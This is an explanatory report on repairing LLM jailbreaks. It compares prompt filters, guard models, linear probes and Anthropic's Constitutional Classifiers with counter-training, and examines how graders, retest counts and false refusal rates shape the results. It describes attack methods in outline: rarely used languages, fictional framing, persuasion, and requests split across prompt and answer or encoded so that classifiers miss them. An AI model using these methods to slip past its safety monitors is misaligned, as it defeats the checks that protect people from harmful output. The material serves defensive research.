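# Prompt filtering, counter-training and rewritten refusals as repairs for jailbreaks: how well they work

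## What happens after a jailbreak is found, and how a repair is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write about almost anything their training data covers, including material their developers do not want them to provide, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. Developers therefore train the models to refuse some requests and put further checks around them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce content these safeguards should prevent. Kumari, in *Explained*, attributes the weakness to a conflict between building models to follow instructions and then training them to refuse some, and adds that the safety training may not cover every way of framing a request.

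A developer who learns of a jailbreak has three main repairs. It can filter prompts before they reach the model. It can train the model further on jailbreaks paired with the responses the model should have given, which is counter-training, usually called adversarial training in the literature. Or it can rewrite the refusal itself. How well any of these appears to work depends heavily on how it is measured.

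### From report to retest

A repair begins when the developer's own testers or someone outside the company reports a jailbreak. Outsiders do not always know where to send a report. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* treats effective reporting channels for external researchers as a matter of public safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened such a channel in July 2026 through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit flaws. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the companies in this industry body also share information about jailbreaks with one another, so a finding at one firm can start a repair at another.

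The developer confirms the finding by rerunning the prompt several times, because a model's output varies between runs, and having someone check whether the answers contain what the safeguards should have stopped. It then rates the severity, chooses a repair and retests the system. Anthropic went through this cycle in 2026 with a new classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model. According to the company's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

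To see where each repair acts, suppose a newspaper runs a chatbot for its crossword. The model has tomorrow's solutions so it can write hints, but it must not give them out. A reader finds an odd wording that makes it print the whole solved grid.

A prompt filter checks the user's message before it reaches the chatbot, and leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. The filter is often a guard model, a second model trained to classify text as allowed or harmful. If it detects the jailbreak's odd wording, or the request behind it, it blocks the message.

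Counter-training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. The newspaper collects the odd wording, adds variants, pairs each with a proper reply and continues training the model on these pairs. The message still reaches the model, which now declines.

Rewriting the refusal changes how the model declines. The old refusal template might have been "Sorry, no help with that." A new one might include a note that the solutions come out at midnight and a hint for the clue the reader is stuck on, which would make it a safe completion, an answer that gives as much help as is safe. The newspaper can put the new wording into the training examples, into the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) or only into the text on the reader's screen. New training examples or instructions can change whether the model gives the grid away,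 but a new on-screen notice changes only what the reader sees after the system has refused.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into model-level and system-level ones. Filters are system-level and counter-training is model-level, while a refusal template can be either. A tester who sees only the final reply cannot tell whether the filter stopped the message or the model declined it. If the filter alone stopped it, the model is still as vulnerable as before to any message that gets past the filter. A careful tester therefore runs the model both with and without the filter.

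### Rating the severity

Developers learn of more jailbreaks than they can repair at once, and some give an attacker far more than others. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released Version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. According to Kumari, it is meant to let organisations identify the most serious weaknesses and fix those first. It is modelled on CVSS, the scoring system that security teams already use for software flaws.

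Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives the fullest account of the scoring. An assessor scores each of four components from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious the jailbreak is, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools already offer | The model performs cyberattacks about as well as one without safeguards |
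| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person must steer it throughout | A novice can run it with little effort, and the task is automated |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

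The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain weighs most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Tom's Hardware illustrates this with a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy that service, so the gain is zero unless the model outperforms the services on sale. A flaw with zero gain can still be harmful, but the developer should handle it through ordinary platform policies and security ratings.

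The assessor measures how much a jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time, so its score can fall even if nobody repairs it. A draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same behaviour scores nothing today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

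Anthropic's draft is a clear forerunner of the Forum's framework. It uses nearly the same four axes and sorts jailbreaks into five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but says it has no confirmation that Anthropic contributed to the later one. The July draft also lets assessors raise a score above the calculated level, but not lower it. One listed reason for raising it is the lack of a near-term repair, so a jailbreak can be rated more severe if it is hard to repair.

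The Forum is taking comments on Version 1.0 until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then. Even a finished version would rate the jailbreak, not the repair, but the rating can help testers decide what to retest. If a jailbreak scored three for scope because it worked in two unrelated categories of attack, a retest in only one would not show whether the repair worked in the other.

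### The two rates

Most of the evidence on repairs consists of two rates. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that yield a harmful answer, according to a stated grader. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses or blocks, a failure also called over-refusal or a false positive.

Either number can look perfect by itself. If the crossword chatbot refused every message, no jailbreak would succeed, but no reader would get a hint. If it had no safeguards, it would never refuse a legitimate question, but it would give the grid to anyone who asked. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 5% may be excellent or worthless, depending on how it changes the false refusal rate.

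The filter on Claude Fable 5 has what Anthropic calls a safety margin: it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Widening the margin lowers the attack success rate and raises the false refusal rate. The two rates do not always move in opposite directions, however. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark that pairs each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart, reports both a risk score and an over-refusal score. Its scoring guide includes the case of a model that does badly on both, refusing harmless requests while still answering harmful ones.

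The effect of these rates also depends on how many messages are jailbreak attempts. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts. A filter that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else will block 95 attempts and 999 legitimate messages. Even with a false refusal rate of only 1%, more than nine in ten of the messages it blocks are legitimate.

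### What a clean test can miss

Suppose the newspaper repairs its chatbot, then tries the jailbreak 100 times and it fails every time. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate may well be higher. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. For p = 3%, that chance is just under 5%, the conventional threshold for ruling a value out. So 100 failures in a row rule out true rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

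Even a 2% or 3% success rate is a problem, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the probability that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. The newspaper's 100-attempt retest would miss this weakness roughly one time in eight.

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real cases can depart from this in either direction. If 2% of requests always succeed and the other 98% never do, the average is still 2% per attempt, but repeating a request doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. The calculations still show that a success rate means little without the number of attempts, and that a rate per attempt is different from a rate per request. Many papers report the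 rate per request, counting a request as a success if any of several answers passes the grader.

### How the grader decides the result

Researchers usually use an automated grader to decide whether an answer is harmful, since a large test produces thousands of answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much the choice of grader matters. They ran eight kinds of attack against three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 harmful requests from a standard collection called AdvBench, which gives 150 combinations of request and model for each attack.

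They graded the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A classifier fine-tuned on human preferences between pairs of answers gives each answer a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a successful jailbreak. The rubric-based grader is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows written instructions from an earlier project, StrongREJECT. It scores a refusal as zero. For any other answer, it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is and combines the two ratings into a score from zero to one, where anything above 0.5 again counts as a success.

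| Kind of attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Rubric-based grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Attacks in languages with little training data ranked first of the eight under keyword matching, with 144 successes in 150, but last under the rubric, with 4. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of 50 final answers from Vicuna only translated the request back into English. These answers neither refused nor helped, but keyword matching counts them as compliance.

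The results on fictional-scenario attacks, where the classifier found no successes and the rubric found 56, show that no grader is simply stricter than the others in a way readers could adjust for. The graders differ on which answers count as successes, and without human labels for each answer, nobody can say how often each grader is wrong.

Keyword matching can misjudge repairs that rewrite refusals, because a safe completion may contain no refusal phrase. If the crossword chatbot replies that the solutions appear at midnight and offers a hint for 14 across, a keyword grader may well record a successful jailbreak, which makes the repair look like a failure. The grader would also mark a reply as safe if it opened with an apology and then printed the grid.

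An attack's measured success also depends on how many attempts it gets. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first compared a rewriting attack, which had up to 25 answers per request, with a fictional-scenario attack, which had one. Rewriting led by 64% to 32%. They then allowed each attack at most five answers, which also meant cutting rewriting from five parallel searches to one, and the fictional scenarios led by 66% to 16%. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes, but it shows that a ranking of attacks, or of defences against them, holds only for the number of answers and searches the testers allowed.

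Their experiment on repeated attempts, which used no jailbreak, bears most directly on retesting. The researchers sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests in their original wording and sampled 100 answers to each, at a common default setting for how much the output varies. In the main benchmark, with one answer per request, none of these requests had succeeded under any of the three graders. With 100 answers, the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose to 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. An informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%.

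Part of that rise may come from the grader. By the study's own calculation, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless answers. The hand count suggests that such errors do not explain most of the result, though it relies on one person's judgment. The models are also small, and two are old by the field's standards. Nobody checked the rubric-based grader against human labels in this setting, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment or claim statistical significance. The study's percentages should not be applied to the large commercial models of 2026. But the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too wide for these weaknesses to explain, and the back-translated answers account for much of it.

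### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

In most retests, the developer runs a fixed set of prompts before and after the repair and takes the difference as the improvement. A fixed set makes systems comparable and lets others repeat the test. But its attacks were written before the repair existed, and an adaptive attacker would change the attack in response to the defence, starting by looking for whatever the repair missed. If the developer has counter-trained on the same prompts it tests with, a good score may show only that the model has learned those prompts.

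Tests that search for new combinations of known techniques fall between the two. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes one such test, published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The test combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI defined as single reusable techniques that unlock more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. Against the same safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5, the random attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided attacks found 385, a difference due to the attacker's skill.

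Two of the four models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, yielded none. FAR.AI cautions that meeting its standard "does not make a model secure", because the standard covers only techniques that are already public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also criticizes developers for usually comparing a model only with its predecessor, which can show improvement without establishing that the new model is secure. The same limit applies to measuring a single repair. If the attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts falls from 40% to 5%, that is good evidence that the repair works against those prompts, but 5% likely underestimates the success rate of attackers who can write new ones.

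## The case for filtering prompts before the model answers

Attackers can keep writing new jailbreaks, so a developer will probably have to repair its system many times. The main argument for filters is that each repair is quick, because the developer does not have to retrain the main model. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. A US export-control order followed, which led Anthropic to suspend the model on June 12. By June 30 Anthropic had a new classifier ready, and the repair it describes did not involve retraining Fable 5. The company had strong reason to hurry, and it concedes that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

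A filter is also easy to test separately from the model. The developer can run it over thousands of stored prompts and count its mistakes without generating any answers. The developer can also test it in a shadow deployment, where it runs on live traffic and logs what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. Testing a counter-trained model requires generating and grading an answer to every prompt.

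Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic add in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they could respond to weaknesses found in their filter during development by changing its written rules and generating new training data, without collecting examples by hand. They turned to filters partly because, in their early experiments, fine-tuning the main model on successful attacks did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. They describe a filter as one layer of protection among several and don't claim that it is perfect.

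### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter blocks any prompt that contains a word or pattern from a forbidden list. The newspaper with the crossword chatbot could block every message that contains both "solution" and "grid". This takes almost no computation, and the newspaper can always find out which entry caused a block. But the filter ignores meaning, so it would let through a reader who asks for "all of tomorrow's answers" and block one who asks whether every grid has only one solution.

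Some pattern checks use statistics instead of a list. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes a filter for disguised text that counts characters per token. A token is a word or word fragment that a language model processes as one unit. Ordinary English breaks into fairly long tokens and scrambled text into short ones, so a low count suggests disguise, but it doesn't show what the user is asking for.

A perplexity filter measures how improbable the text is. A language model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a prompt x of n tokens, the filter computes

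PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1 in 20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. In a string of gibberish, each token might have a probability of 1 in 5,000, which gives a perplexity of 5,000. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a set limit.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two versions of this filter against jailbreaks in which an automated search adds a string of near-gibberish to a request. One version scores the whole prompt and the other scores it ten tokens at a time. Across five small models, at most 1% of these jailbreaks passed either version. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for more natural strings. Up to 32% of these strings passed the ten-token version, but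 they were less effective as jailbreaks. The two versions also flagged an average of 6.3% and 8.9% of ordinary instructions, respectively, and the ten-token version flagged 16% with one of the models. Jain and colleagues concluded that losing about one legitimate query in ten "would be untenable", but that a filter like this could still pick out prompts for further checks.

They had set the limit at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests, so every one of those requests passes when it comes without a jailbreak. A perplexity filter measures only how unusual the wording is, so it passes jailbreaks in fluent prose as well as these plainly worded requests. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 such jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and ran them against six open-weight models. The perplexity filter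 flagged none of the 3,000 test records. This is partly because they define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with ordinary perplexity. The result doesn't show what share of all jailbreaks are of this kind, but the prompts were already circulating in public, so an attacker would not have to invent them.

A guard model uses the meaning of a text to estimate the probability that it belongs to a forbidden category. Llama Guard, which *Broken-Token* gives as an example, screens both prompts and responses. A guard model can recognise a request for the crossword solutions in a paraphrase or in French, but it can miss requests that are unlike its training examples. Sharma and colleagues found that increasing the size of their guard model, the amount of training data or the variety of disguises in that data generally led to more detected jailbreaks at the same false refusal rate. The drawback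 is that a second language model has to process every message. If it receives only the prompt, it also has to predict whether the answer will be harmful.

Linear probes need far less computation than a separate guard model. They use activations, which are numbers the main model already computes as it processes text. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

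A linear probe can detect only what a weighted sum of the model's activations reveals. Each probe fits one model, so a new main model needs a new probe, and a business that rents a model without access to its activations cannot build one. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their guard models did. A probe can stop the answer, but it is not strictly a prompt filter, because the main model must process the prompt before there are any activations to check.

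### The blocking threshold and the safety margin

Guard models and probes score each message, and the developer sets the threshold at which the system blocks it. Suppose the crossword chatbot's guard model gives "Print the whole grid" a score of 0.97, "Which letters are in the four corners?" 0.60 and "Is 14 across an anagram?" 0.04. The system would block the question about the corners if the threshold were 0.50, but would answer it if the threshold were 0.80.

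Developers partly choose a filter's false refusal rate when they set its thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false refusals. The rate could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. It could not exceed 5% on WildChat's single questions, and it could rise by at most five percentage points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal.

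A filter has a safety margin when it blocks a type of request even though most requests of that type are innocent. Anthropic made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models. The company trains its cybersecurity classifier to distinguish four categories of request. Among these, the classifier should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and allow benign uses, such as debugging. It should also block high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. Security professionals do this as part of their job, but Anthropic does not yet have good enough controls to limit access to people it can trust.

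Most of the safety margin falls in the remaining category, low-risk dual use, which includes looking for weaknesses that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. A blocked request to Fable 5 falls back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says its biology classifier has a similar margin.

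The margin also makes some jailbreaks less valuable. A jailbreak that barely gets past the filter gives the attacker material the developer already considered probably harmless. Anthropic puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026, including Amazon's, in this group. To support this, it showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic is judging its own product, but outsiders can repeat the comparison with other models. A margin helps less against a jailbreak that completely disguises a request, because the filter may score a dangerous request as low as an innocent one.

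### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, are guard models trained from a "constitution", a written set of rules listing the kinds of content to block and to allow. For example, Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. In the version about chemical weapons, the allowed list covers the chemistry of cooking, cosmetics and school laboratories. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam, so that the classifier learns to detect content about chemical weapons rather than everything that sounds bad.

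Next, a language model without safety training writes prompts on every topic in the constitution, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks. Finally, they add a large pool of harmless text so that the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like.

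They use this material to train two classifiers. The input classifier judges the whole prompt before the main model answers. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users therefore do not have to wait for the full answer, but the stop can come too late. In a check based on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, 117 (1.17%) already contained harmful information by the time the output classifier stopped them.

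The paper's main results come from two different systems. People attacked a prototype, while the automated test and the published overhead, including the low refusal rate, are for a later version. The prototype's robustness therefore shouldn't be combined with the later version's low refusal rate.

In the human test, Anthropic and HackerOne invited 405 people to attack a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model behind the prototype, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine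 contained answers to more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

These results are strong, but the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The results show that a guard model can withstand months of skilled attack if its developer accepts a very large number of false refusals.

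Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by the goal itself. A technique that worked on only some of the questions would, in his view, already show worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. They illustrate the point with a simple calculation. Someone with an unguarded model completes each step with probability 0.95. Against the filter, they assume that the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which lowers the chance of completing a step to 0.50. The average chance per step is then

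0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

If the chance of success at each step falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million. But this holds only if the steps are independent and nobody gets a second try. The researchers acknowledge that real novices could recover from some errors by asking again. Some harms also take only one or two steps, and Willison suggests that a partial jailbreak may be enough for those.

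For the automated test, the researchers trained smaller classifiers on the rules about chemical weapons, with a much longer list of allowed topics. They then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Using both classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. A subset of 5,681 attempts used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the classifiers did more than memorise attacks from that data. However, nobody in this test was adapting their attacks to the defence.

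The later version added far fewer refusals than the prototype. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the rise is not statistically significant, so the true rise could be zero or somewhat larger than measured. The figure also depends on the classifiers' narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the prototype's broader rules on weapons of mass destruction, the system refused about 1.74% of production traffic. And because the sample came from general traffic, it is a poor guide to the effect on chemists, whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked more often.

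The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computing each answer. The researchers estimated this from Anthropic's prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges, in which prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. The added cost would be different for a service with shorter prompts or longer answers.

### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a system protected by Constitutional Classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company, 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of one answer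 and change the technique for several questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same results, but HackerOne ran the challenge with Anthropic, so its account is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic says the conditions favoured the attackers. An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first successful attack. The advocates' argument about speed matters most here, because a filter that resists for five days is much more useful if the developer can improve it on the sixth. But the developer has to notice the successful attack first, and an attacker outside a competition has no reason to report it.

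The challenge showed that a universal jailbreak can beat classifiers of this kind, even though the prototype test had not produced one. Anthropic kept looking for such jailbreaks, and in May 2025 it moved the participants of a further bounty programme on to its new model, Claude Opus 4, to test the classifiers there (Anthropic, 2025).

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing showed that a jailbreak could succeed if the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own, because the input classifier judged only the prompt and the output classifier judged only the answer. Some attackers scattered a request through an otherwise innocent prompt. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that only someone who had read the prompt could interpret it.

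The crossword chatbot shows why it helps to judge the prompt and the answer together. A reply that lists thirty unrelated words looks innocent on its own, but it is obviously the solution when read with a prompt about tomorrow's puzzle. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt alone and then keeps reassessing the prompt and answer together as the model writes.

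Disguise of this sort often makes the model's answers worse, which gives some protection by itself. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that others could preserve more of the model's ability.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair, so the researchers split the work into two stages. In the first version, a small guard model screened everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computing, and the user never notices it, so the developer can set the first threshold low and still refuse very few people.

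In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small guard model. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. The researchers therefore trained the probe by giving the most weight to the tokens with its highest harm scores. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not block an answer.

The probe checks every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of them to a guard model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the guard model 0.45. In the researchers' tests, this combination did better than a pair of guard models, apparently because a probe and a guard model make different mistakes. In a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

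Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (previous generation = 100%) | Refusals on production traffic |
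|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two guard models in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% overhead in the last row is a share of the computing the previous classifiers used, not of the main model's computing. Anthropic puts the overhead relative to the main model at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The saving is large by either measure.

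The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop compared with the 0.38-point rise in the 2025 test. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic's summary also presents the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it covers all refused queries. The share of those that were harmless is unknown, but false refusals cannot have exceeded 0.05% of that month's traffic.

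Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand queries, over an estimated 1,736 hours. The successful attack took 30 hours to develop. No technique got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail. The rate of 0.005 per thousand includes the failed queries that go into developing an attack, so it is not comparable with the attack success rates of 86% and 4.4% in the earlier automated test. Once someone has a working technique, its next use may succeed far more often than once in 198,000 attempts.

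The counts are also very small. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Assuming such discoveries are independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even with a new system no better than the old. Other test conditions changed too. The exchange classifier protected a different model than the previous classifiers did. For the two systems with stages, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The new questions could have raised or lowered the rate, while the sample questions should have made the testers' work easier. The final system appears more robust, but these figures do not establish by how much.

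All of these tests are the developer's own. Anthropic built the classifiers, set the questions, paid the testers and used language models to grade the answers. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US government institutes for AI testing and FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but don't report the results of those attacks separately. The choice of testers matters because, according to a footnote, the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the system with two guard models, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record is therefore evidence only about the people who attacked it and the time they spent. FAR.AI, which is outside the company, later tested Claude Fable 5 and also found no universal jailbreak, but it tested the whole system, so the result doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed.

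### What this means for filters that check only the prompt

Most of this evidence comes from systems that check the model's answers as well as the prompts. A business that uses a guard model to check only the prompts sent to its chatbot cannot expect to match the fall from 86% to 4.4%, or the single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

The closest evidence for a prompt-only filter comes from Sharma and colleagues, who tested the parts of their prototype separately on a random tenth of the prompts from the human test. With only the main model's safety training, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier stopped most of these, reducing the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. However, the prototype refused 44% of traffic, and an input classifier with a threshold that refused a tolerable share would probably stop fewer attacks.

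A better prompt filter could narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it, because some prompts don't contain enough information to determine the answer. The crossword chatbot's filter has to predict whether an odd question will produce the solutions. A check on the reply can compare the reply directly with the solutions, although it may also fail if the reply is in code and the key is in the prompt.

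## The case for training the model against the jailbreaks found

Advocates of counter-training argue that a model which recognises a harmful request in any wording can refuse it without a separate filter. A newspaper's crossword chatbot, for example, would refuse to give away tomorrow's solutions whether a reader asked plainly or in the voice of a pirate, and the newspaper would not have to run a second model on every message.

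Counter-training also stays in every copy of a model, whereas a company that publishes a model for download can't make anyone run its filter. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used test of jailbreaks and defences, recommend combining filters with defences built into the model, since a jailbroken model may disguise its answer to get past a filter. They also found that resistance to jailbreaks differed greatly between model families but did not depend on size within a family, which suggests that how developers train a model matters more than how large it is.

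### The counter-training loop

The developer begins by collecting jailbreaks that work on the model. Many known jailbreaks are no use for this. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and had Meta's small open-weight model Llama-3-8B answer each one 64 times. Three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful. 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful answer and five always did. The researchers kept the other 2,388, because each had produced at least one harmful answer to correct and at least one safe answer to train on.

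Next, the developer needs a desired response to each jailbreak, which a person can write or an older model can generate. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use the model's own responses instead. They ask for the harmful content plainly, record the refusal, and train the model to give the same refusal when the request is wrapped in a jailbreak. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) is based on the same idea, that the model should respond the same way because the underlying request is the same. This approach only works if the model already refuses the plain request.

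Fresh responses from the model itself have a practical advantage, since old ones may reflect outdated rules or a weaker model. The evidence that they also give better results is mixed. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained one small model with their method, and the attack success rate was 46.8% lower with the model's own responses than with ready-made ones. But when Irpan and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it answered more of the harmless prompts in one test after training on its predecessor's refusals than after training on its own. The wording of the refusals can matter too. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a recipe that draws each refusal at random from 20 wordings, so that the model does not overfit to a single sentence.

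The developer then adds harmless requests paired with helpful answers and continues training. In the simplest version, each training step adjusts the weights to make the desired response more likely after its prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Finally, the developer retests the model on jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the training data, and repeats the process with any jailbreaks that still work. Retesting can take far more processor time than training. Coalson and Hong estimate that their project used 5,200 hours, about 80% of it for generating jailbreaks and only 6% for training models.

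### Training against the worst case

A fixed list of jailbreaks soon goes out of date, because the model changes as it learns. Adversarial training in the strict sense therefore searches for a new attack on the current model at each step. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, write the aim as a min-max objective:

max over θ of E [ min over δ in T(x) of z(θ, h(x) + δ, r, c) ]

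z(θ, h, r, c) = log P(r | h; θ) − log P(c | h; θ)

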